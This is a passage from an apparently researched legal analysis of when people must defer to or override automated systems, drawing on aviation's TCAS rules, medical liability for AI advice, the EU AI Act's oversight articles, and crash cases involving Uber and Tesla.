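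The *Explanatory Notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describe the immunity after a handover more narrowly than the Act does. In the notes, it applies where careful and competent driving "could not have avoided" an offence, which is close to the wording the Law Commissions had abandoned. Courts may use explanatory notes to understand a statute, but the notes can't replace its words, so the Act's wider test should prevail.

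A lot still depends on how a court reads the phrase "in the circumstances". If the circumstances include the fact that she was lawfully watching a film two seconds earlier, she can meet the standard. If they include only the road, the weather and the traffic, the court will compare her with a driver who was alert all along. The history of the defence supports the first reading, since the Law Commissions widened it partly because people find it hard to re-engage with driving.

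Section 47(3) matters most for offences that require no fault, such as driving the wrong way along a one-way street. It adds less to a charge of careless driving, because the prosecution must already prove that her driving fell below the standard of a competent and careful driver. If she swerved into the motorcyclist, the outcome would depend on whether such a driver, surprised in the same way, might have swerved without looking.

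The first condition could cause trouble for someone who takes over needlessly. Suppose the car is braking gently but adequately for the van, and she reasonably thinks it will crash, so she steers into an empty bus lane where she is not allowed to drive. Nobody is hurt, and her driving was careful in the circumstances. She keeps her immunity only if a court accepts that the offence resulted from something the vehicle did, even though the vehicle was braking correctly when it alarmed her.

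## How aviation, medicine and the EU AI Act treat a human who disagrees with the system

A driver who takes over from an automated car has a second or two to decide whether to trust it, and a court may later decide whether she acted reasonably. Airline pilots face less uncertainty in one kind of emergency because the rules establish in advance whether the pilot or the machine has priority. Doctors may reject a computer's advice, and the law then compares their actions with what competent colleagues would have done. The EU AI Act requires companies to ensure that a person can overrule certain systems, but it does not specify when that person must do so.

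### Why two pilots need the same answer

Large airliners carry TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), written by Germany's air accident investigators (BFU) after a collision near Überlingen, explains how it works. The system sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, bearing and height. Every second, it recalculates the time until each aircraft will be closest. At cruising height, it issues a traffic advisory when that time falls to 48 seconds, so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft. If the conflict remains at 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction about climbing or descending.

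When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend" at almost the same moment. TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. In the 30 seconds then left before the aircraft meet, each can move about 750 feet up or down, or slightly less because the rate takes time to build up. Two aircraft that began at the same height would therefore pass about 1,500 feet apart. If one pilot ignored the advisory and stayed level, they would pass about 750 feet apart. If that pilot did the opposite of the advisory at the same rate while the other crew followed theirs, the aircraft would still be at the same height when they met.

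A pilot who thinks it safer to descend is predicting what the other aircraft will do, but he cannot hear that TCAS has just instructed the other crew to descend too.

### Suruga Bay and Überlingen

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 with 427 people on board came into conflict with a Japan Airlines DC-10 over Suruga Bay. A trainee controller had mixed up the flights and told the 747 to descend instead of the DC-10. SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* recounts that TCAS issued coordinated advisories to the two crews. The DC-10's crew followed their advisory to descend, but the 747's crew followed the controller's conflicting instruction and descended too.

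According to Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*, the 747's captain did not climb because he thought that pitching up might be more dangerous, since the aircraft had too little thrust and could stall. The trainee's supervisor tried to correct the mistake but used the number of a flight that was not there. The 747's crew finally avoided a collision, but the manoeuvre injured 100 people on board.

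Japanese investigators concluded in an interim report that both the confused communications and the manoeuvre against the warning system (TCAS) had caused the near miss (The Japan Times, *JAL near collision report released*, 2001). In their final report, published in July 2002, the month of the Überlingen collision, they called on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to make clear that TCAS takes precedence over controllers.

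Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at right angles at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. A single controller in Zurich was handling both, as well as a delayed Airbus on another frequency at the next workstation. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alarm that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens and tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

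The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. The pilot was already pushing the control column forward when TCAS issued an advisory to climb. A copilot with no assigned role on the flight pointed out that the advisory was to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the advisory, repeated his instruction and told them the other aircraft, a 757, was on their right, when it was on their left. The 757's crew followed their own TCAS advisory to descend. The two aircraft lost height at nearly the same rate and collided at 34,890 feet, killing everyone on board both.

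The Tupolev crew's decision was wrong but understandable. The controller had told them twice to descend and had mentioned the other aircraft. Their manual described controllers' instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, although it also prohibited manoeuvring against an advisory. ICAO's procedures allowed captains to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. None of the Tupolev's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator. The BFU listed the crew's manoeuvre among the immediate causes of the accident and the incomplete, contradictory rules among the underlying ones.

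A rule that asked pilots only to be reasonable would not have kept the aircraft apart, though a court applying a test of reasonable belief might well have excused the Tupolev's crew. The controller and the two crews each had different information, and their responses were incompatible. A rule can prevent this only if every pilot follows the same source. It also helps if the source is good, and the BFU thought that a pilot in this situation has no better basis for a decision than TCAS.

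ICAO amended its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*. The 2002 version of the system could reverse its advisories during an encounter, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and the aircraft over Überlingen did not meet the conditions. Engineers have since made the system better at reversing when both aircraft are moving the same way, which allows for a pilot who disobeys. European law has required this later version on large aircraft since December 2015.

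### The rule today and the captain's authority

The current British rule, inherited from EU law, is in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. Pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, "unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. When a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

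The exception applies to the duty to follow the advisory, but not to the ban on doing the opposite. If the Japanese captain was right that climbing would have stalled his aircraft, the rule as now worded would allow him to decline to climb, but not to descend. If he stayed level and the other crew followed its own advisory, the aircraft would be several hundred feet apart. The exception also depends on whether following the advisory would endanger the aircraft, not on whether the pilot believes it would, although only the pilot can apply the exception in time.

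Regulators and pilots' representatives read the exception narrowly. *SIB 2013-11R1* (2013), a bulletin from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, warned that some manuals might lead crews to think they could disregard an advisory because of what they saw. *Follow the TCAS RA*, from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, says that situations in which following an advisory would be unsafe are "extremely rare".

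Even so, many pilots have not followed the rule. In 2020, OPSGROUP, an organisation for people who run and fly international flights, reported on a study by Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic. Over twelve months in the busiest part of Europe, pilots flew only 38% of advisories correctly, and 34% of aircraft moved in the wrong direction. A 2015 Eurocontrol review examined 90 cases in which aircraft came too close to each other en route. In two of the seven cases in the most serious category, a crew had failed to follow an advisory. Airline pilots train for these events and fly with a colleague who can correct them, so a legislator should not expect a similar rule to work better for drivers.

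The priority of TCAS has to fit with the older principle, stated in ICAO's Rules of the Air, that the captain has final authority over the aircraft. American regulations let a pilot break other rules as far as an emergency requires. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, nothing in the rules relieves the captain of responsibility for taking whatever action "will best avert collision".

These principles are compatible because a person can have the final say and still make an unacceptable decision. A captain can refuse an advisory, and nobody on the ground can take the controls from him, but he must answer for the refusal. Under American guidance from 2001, which BFU reproduces, a crew that did not respond to an advisory took responsibility for safe operation.

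The captain is also responsible for dangers that TCAS has not flagged. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so a pilot who sees a glider without one must avoid it even though he has heard no alert. Pilots therefore have a clear duty to act on an unflagged danger, and the system takes priority only once it has issued an instruction. A traffic advisory does not give it priority, and Boeing's training manual told crews not to manoeuvre on the basis of one alone, because doing so might bring the aircraft closer together.

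### What happened on Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. One respondent to the Law Commissions cited it as a case of pilots overruling automation, but the accident report does not support that reading. According to Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report by the French investigators, the BEA, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The flight control system rejected the unreliable data, disengaged the autopilot and autothrottle, and reverted to a mode with fewer protections, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft.

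In its final report on Air France 447, the BEA blames the crew's "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The pilot flying kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew failed to react to repeated stall alarms. They do not seem to have considered the alarm and decided that they knew better. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash* quotes the BEA's director as saying that they "had not understood the situation". He added that the same thing could have happened to a different crew.

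According to AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012), the pilot may have raised the nose because he was following commands from the flight director, the part of the automation that shows pilots how to pitch and bank. This explanation is less certain than the loss of the autopilot, because the recorder could not store what the flight director had displayed and investigators had to reconstruct it.

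In a car, the nearest equivalent would be a transition demand that gave the driver no time to prepare and came with confusing information. The accident shows how badly even professionals can perform in that situation, but it is poor evidence that people override machines too readily.

### A doctor who rejects the advice

Courts judge a doctor who disagrees with a computer by the standards of her profession, not by a fixed rule about which of them prevails. In English law, since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor has not been negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that this opinion must have a logical basis. American courts also compare doctors with their competent colleagues.

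Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what the American approach means for a doctor who receives advice from an AI system. The system may recommend the standard treatment or an unusual one, its advice may be right or wrong for this patient, and the doctor may follow or reject it. Of the eight combinations, four end well because the doctor follows correct advice or rejects incorrect advice. The other four harm the patient:

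| The AI system recommends | For this patient, the advice is | The doctor | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | Correct | Rejects it | Probably |
| Standard treatment | Incorrect | Follows it | Probably not |
| Unusual treatment | Correct | Rejects it and gives the standard treatment | Probably not |
| Unusual treatment | Incorrect | Follows it | Probably |

In every row, the doctor's liability depends on whether her own treatment departed from the standard of care, whatever the system advised. These were predictions because there was essentially no case law on medical AI at the time, as AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* noted.

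This approach gives doctors an incentive to stick to standard care even when the system is probably right. Suppose a system recommends an unusually high dose for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A doctor who always follows the advice harms ten patients and may be liable to all ten, while one who always gives the standard dose harms 90 and is probably liable to none. Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use AI was to confirm what the doctor already planned to do. Radiology Business quotes their worry that the law "incentivizes physicians to minimize the potential value of AI".

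They expected this to change in stages. According to HealthExec, they thought courts would probably accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual treatment well before holding doctors liable for rejecting its advice. MedTech Dive reports that they also suggested AI might eventually become part of the standard of care. A doctor who rejected correct but unusual advice could then be liable for any resulting harm, and the incentive to ignore the system would weaken or even reverse.

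Medicine had not reached that point by October 2025. Medical Economics (2025) reported that Sara Gerke, who co-wrote the paper, thought physicians and hospitals still bore the liability. Her team had held focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the EU. The surgeons generally accepted that they were ultimately responsible even when they used AI. They did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so. Such a small group cannot establish what the profession as a whole thinks or what a court would decide. Other researchers have put similar cases to mock jurors.

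Some lawmakers have written the doctor's responsibility into law. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to review the records the AI creates.

A doctor may also have to notice something the system has given no advice about. Suppose a program that marks suspicious areas on scans leaves a visible tumour unmarked, and a radiologist who relied on the program misses it too. If a competent radiologist would have found the tumour, she has probably been negligent, because her job was to read the scan. Automation bias may explain her mistake without excusing it. Like someone supervising an automated car, she has a duty that does not depend on an alert, but she usually has minutes to fulfil it and can look again.

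### The power to overrule in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or put their names on them, and high-risk systems include many used for hiring, education and border control. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely with a button or something similar. Each of these requirements applies as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

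Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a recruiter who thinks hiring software has wrongly rejected a good applicant must have a way to put the applicant back on the list, but the article does not oblige her to use it.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to deployers, the organisations or people who use high-risk AI systems in their work. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use.

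The duty to suspend a system under Article 26 is the closest the Act comes to a duty to intervene, and it does not depend on an alert. The test seems to be objective, since a deployer can have reason to suspect a risk without suspecting one. But it requires the deployer to stop using the system rather than correct a single decision. If a nurse notices a dangerous output, the hospital may have to suspend the system. Her own duty to protect the patient comes from her contract, her professional rules and national law.

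A self-employed doctor is an exception because she can be the deployer herself, and would then have to suspend a system she had reason to think was dangerous. People who use AI only for personal purposes are not deployers.

EU lawmakers addressed Article 14 to providers, so a court would need some other basis for holding an overseer liable. One could argue that the article still implies a duty for individuals, since there is little point in enabling someone to detect and correct mistakes if she may then ignore them. Even without such a duty, the Act may make it easier to hold an overseer liable on another basis, because someone with training, authority and a working stop button can hardly argue that she had no power to prevent the harm.

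Neither article applies yet. The EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for stand-alone systems would have begun six days later. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products covered by EU product safety law, such as lifts and toys, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

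Most of this does not apply directly to cars. The Act puts the EU's vehicle approval laws in a separate list, Section B of Annex I, and leaves products on that list mainly to their own rules. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to the same list (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). When the European Commission writes new technical rules for vehicles, it must take into account the design requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 14, but it need not consider the deployers' duties in Article 26.

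### Clear rules, unusual cases and who pays

Aviation has by far the clearest rule, which pilots can learn in a minute and apply in five seconds. A doctor may not learn what the standard of care required until years later, when expert witnesses disagree about it. Under the AI Act, an overseer will know that she is allowed to stop the system, but will have to look elsewhere to find out whether she is required to.

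When the system is wrong in a way that its designers did not foresee, a clear rule makes people follow a bad instruction. Aviation accepts this risk because it expects pilots to be wrong more often when they choose for themselves. To use invented figures, if TCAS gave a harmful instruction in one encounter in 1,000, and pilots relying on their own judgement chose badly in 20, there would still be 19 fewer bad choices with the rule. The argument would fail for a system that was wrong more often than the people using it.

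Doctors can examine the patient and depart from the guidelines, so medicine should handle unusual cases better, but fear of liability pushes them towards the usual treatment even when a patient needs something else. The AI Act gives overseers discretion, but improves their judgement only as far as training and a well-designed display can. Nothing in Article 14 protects people who are harmed when an overseer overrides the system needlessly.

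Who bears the consequences of a mistake also varies. On international flights, airlines must compensate passengers for injury or death up to a fixed limit even if nobody was at fault, so such claims do not depend on whether the pilot should have obeyed the system. Individuals can still face criminal charges. After the near miss over Suruga Bay, Japanese courts convicted the two controllers of professional negligence, but prosecutors did not charge the captain who had disregarded the advisory.

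In medicine, a patient harmed by standard treatment that was wrong for her may receive no compensation, because nobody was negligent. If the doctor was negligent, she or the hospital usually pays, although a contract with the software's supplier can shift some of the cost. The AI Act requires companies to pay for design, training and staff, and a company that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The fine does not compensate the injured patient, and the Commission withdrew its proposal for a directive on AI liability in 2025, so the patient has to rely on product liability rules and her own country's law.

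### What would work in a car

The woman approaching the van could not follow a rule like aviation's, because her car has issued no instruction. Nor has it coordinated a manoeuvre with the lorry behind or the motorcyclist in the next lane, and such coordination is the reason TCAS has priority. The case for requiring drivers to defer to their cars will be much stronger if cars and lorries one day coordinate manoeuvres by radio, because a driver who swerved out of a coordinated manoeuvre would then be making the same mistake as the Tupolev crew.

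Drivers could still use aviation's distinction between declining a manoeuvre and doing the opposite. A simple rule might be that a driver may brake harder in her own lane but may steer out of it only if she has checked that the next lane is clear. Other road users are more likely to expect hard braking than a swerve, and a driver with two seconds to act can remember a rule about direction more easily than she can compare probabilities. The rule would need exceptions, such as when a lorry is close behind her or coming towards her.

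The medical approach suits a human who supervises the system better than one who only has to be ready to take over, because a supervisor must look for herself, as a radiologist does. A court can ask other radiologists how they read scans, but no profession has an accepted practice for looking up from a movie in a car that is driving itself at 100 km/h.

Judging people in automated cars by what ordinary careful drivers do could create a problem that also arises in medicine. A car may sometimes handle a hazard in an unusual way that is better than what a human driver would have done. If its user knows that a court will compare her with a human driver, she has a reason to override the car and do the usual thing, just as a doctor has a reason to give the standard dose.

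The AI Act's approach would work best for people who oversee vehicles as a job, such as Germany's technical supervisors. Their employer can train them, limit the number of vehicles each person handles and give them the authority to stop a shuttle without asking a manager. A private driver has no employer, so the manufacturer and regulator would have to make sure she could intervene effectively. Stopping a car safely is also harder than switching off hiring software and reading the applications by hand, because a car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the drivers behind it.

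## How courts, juries and the public have judged people who did not intervene

No published court decision seems to concern a driver who saw a danger and did nothing because she believed her car would deal with it. Most of the people whose cases have reached the courts were looking somewhere else. Their cases still show how prosecutors and juries divide blame between a person and a company when a system gives no useful alert. Researchers have partly filled this gap by asking members of the public to judge hypothetical crashes and medical mistakes.

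### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber paid the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so her duty to intervene did not depend on an alert.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system did:

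| Seconds before impact | The system |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle and places her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and begins a one-second pause during which it suppresses braking |
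| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The safety driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. When the alert came, the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

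Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. She had been looking at the same spot for 34% of the time the car was moving on that trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Police found that her phone had been streaming a television talent show.

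The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed 29 metres to stop, and it would have covered another 20 metres during a one-second reaction time. To stop in time, Vasquez would therefore have had to recognise the danger about two and a half seconds before the impact.

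Even an attentive driver might have hesitated, for the same reason as the woman approaching the van. Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene when a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something. The tablet showed only the route and the car's movement, so a driver could not check whether the system had detected Herzberg. The car also began to slow slightly 1.5 seconds before the impact. It was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, but a driver who felt this could have thought the car was responding to the pedestrian.

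The courts never had to consider any of that, because Vasquez had not been watching. In 2020 a grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. A county prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and the company settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

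The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of protection against complacency, along with Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. But the NTSB does not assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

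Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the developer's own claim, and nobody could test it on the real event. If it is right, the engineering of the time could have prevented the crash, which strengthens the case that the company shared the blame.

### A red light in Gardena

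The person supervising an automated system need not be an employee. On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad, a limousine driver, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, when his Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, and ran a red light at 74 mph (119 km/h), according to Fortune (2023). It hit another car and killed the two people inside. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter in October 2021. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving partially automated driving.

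He pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years, but in June 2023 the judge gave him probation, which lasted two years according to Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation*. The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision* adds that he also had to spend 90 days under house arrest and do community service.

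The same article mentions a Tesla engineer's testimony that nobody had applied the brakes. The Associated Press reported that the engineer also said sensors had registered a hand on the steering wheel. The test-track experiments showed that a hand on the wheel does not prove a driver is watching. Riad may have been looking away, or he may have seen the red light and expected the car to stop. His plea meant that no court had to decide which, and as the person supervising the car he would have been at fault either way.

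Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. A woman whose husband died in the crash blamed both the driver and the company and thought probation was too lenient, according to Claims Journal's *As Criminal Case Against Tesla Driver Wraps Up, Questions About Autopilot Endure* (2023). Experts quoted in the article saw the prosecution as a warning to other drivers not to rely on such systems. In December 2023, after a two-year federal investigation, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to improve how they check that drivers are paying attention.

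### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury in Miami was the first to divide the blame for such a crash between an inattentive driver and the carmaker, and to award large damages against the carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

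The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out facts that both sides mostly accepted before trial. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but did not alert McGee to any of them or use its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash and displayed a visual alert that did not give a cause. The car was then about 46 metres from the point of impact, and at its speed it needed about 55 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s², so an immediate reaction would probably not have prevented the collision.

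McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or 11 seconds at his speed, if he had been watching. He also accepted that detecting a stop sign was his job and not the car's.

The driver's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's limit of 45 mph. The car did not flag the stop sign or the SUV, but about a minute before the crash it had displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

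According to Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict (Tesla, 2025), the plaintiffs argued that the car was defective in three ways: Autopilot worked on a road it was not meant for, it did too little to keep the driver attentive, and its emergency braking covered only obstacles in the car's own lane. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. In the three months that McGee had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again.

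Tesla replied that McGee alone had caused the crash, that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented it, and that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others. Its strongest argument was that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which is an instruction to the car to keep going. The plaintiffs' experts also conceded that he might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot. But Tesla knew from its own records that some drivers treated the warnings as an inconvenience, so it had little basis for claiming it could not foresee inattention.

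On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It assessed the compensation due to the parents of Benavides Leon at $59 million, as Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) notes, and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla had to pay only its share of those sums, but it also had to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and do not shrink with its share of the fault. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the resulting figures:

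| | The jury's assessment | What Tesla must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | about $243 million |

More than four-fifths of what Tesla owes is punitive damages. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, so the court did not order him to pay anything for his 67% share of the fault.

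The judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal court of appeals for the region. In September 2026 the plaintiffs told that court that McGee had been misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the court to set the verdict aside and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

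The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the division of fault. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group that filed a brief supporting Tesla, points out that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which depends on whether a product was defective, not on whether its maker behaved badly. The jury therefore made no specific findings about how culpable Tesla was. It also cites *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeal court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Tesla argues that Florida law limits any punitive damages that survive to three times the compensation it owes, or about $128 million, and that the US Constitution limits them to the amount of that compensation, about $43 million.

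According to Electrek, Florida's attorney general made arguments to the Eleventh Circuit that overlap with those behind a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

If the verdict stands, it will show that a manufacturer can be responsible for designing a car that makes it easy for drivers to stop watching the road, even though drivers have a duty to watch it. A different jury might decide otherwise. Fortune (2023) reported that a California jury had cleared Tesla over another fatal crash, but that case is a poor comparison because Tesla said that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on.

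### A driver who watches and trusts the car

No case here involves a driver who saw a danger and relied on the system to respond, but McGee's comes closest. He testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. He held that belief before he looked away, and it may have made him more willing to reach for his phone. When he sat up and saw the SUV, he braked instead of relying on the car to stop.

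A driver who trusts the car may fail to intervene because she has stopped watching the road, or because she is watching but expects the car to act. The second driver would be easier to defend, at least if she delayed only briefly.

There are practical reasons why nobody has reported such a case. The evidence against Vasquez came from phone records and a camera pointing at her face. If the camera had shown her watching the road, investigators would have had little except her own account to tell them whether she had wrongly trusted the car or reacted too slowly. A driver with a competent lawyer may not volunteer that she saw the pedestrian and decided to let the car respond. Researchers, by contrast, could ask the drivers who hit the garbage bag on Volvo's test track why they had not braked, and those drivers had no reason to lie.

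Most civil claims also end before a court gives reasons. Fortune (2025) noted before the Miami trial that suits against Tesla over crashes are often dismissed or settled, which makes jury verdicts unusual. Criminal cases against drivers may end in a plea, as they did in Tempe and Gardena. The lack of a court decision therefore doesn't show that drivers never see a danger and trust the car anyway.

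### Blame when both the human and the machine fail

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. They published a revised version in 2020 as *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Each car in the main scenarios had a main driver and a secondary driver, who monitored the main driver and could override it. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

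In the "bad intervention" scenarios, the main driver kept the car on a course that would miss the pedestrian, but the secondary driver swerved and killed her. In the "missed intervention" scenarios, the main driver kept the car on a course that would hit her, and the secondary driver failed to swerve.

The experiment had three parts. The first compared all four combinations of human and machine, with 786 people in the analysis. The second added ordinary and fully autonomous cars for comparison, with 382 people in the analysis of shared control. The third used dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, with 586 people. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death. Awad and colleagues combined the two ratings because the ratings did not differ significantly.

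After a bad intervention, participants blamed whichever driver had swerved, with no significant difference between human and machine drivers. In the first study, they gave the driver who made the mistake over 60 points more blame than the other driver.

After a missed intervention, participants blamed the human more than the machine. The gap in the first study was about 17 points. The second study gives these ratings, which for the shared cars follow from its regression:

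| Who was driving | Blame for the human | Blame for the machine and its maker |
|---|---|---|
| The machine drove and the human failed to override it | 70 | 60 |
| The human drove and the machine failed to override her | 73 | 49 |
| The machine drove alone | Not at the controls | 76 |

Having a human present reduced the blame on a machine that was driving by 16 points, even though the machine made the same mistake. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they did not seem to be excusing the machine for incompetence. The asymmetry disappeared in the dilemmas, perhaps because it is less obvious in them that anyone has made a mistake.

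In the same regression, a human who swerved needlessly and killed the pedestrian got a rating of about 83, compared with 70 for one who failed to override a car that was about to kill her. People who expect such judgements have a reason to leave the car alone when they are unsure. But the comparison is not quite fair, because after a missed intervention the car is also at fault and can share the blame.

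The scenarios also present the failure to intervene as a mistake, but a jury would first have to decide the hardest question, whether the woman could have known that she needed to intervene. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues found that participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, and still blamed the driver most. This is more worrying than the original asymmetry, because it suggests that explaining human limitations to a jury may not change its verdict.

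In *Blame attribution asymmetry in human-automation cooperation* (2022), Peng Liu and Yong Du ran four experiments in which 1,045 people compared crashes caused by the human in a partly automated car with equivalent crashes caused by the automation. Participants judged the automation's crashes more harshly and wanted more compensation for its victims. Awad and colleagues had found no such difference when only one driver was at fault. Liu and Du gave each crash a single cause, so their results don't contradict Awad and colleagues' findings about shared mistakes. But they do rule out a general tendency to judge machines more leniently than people.

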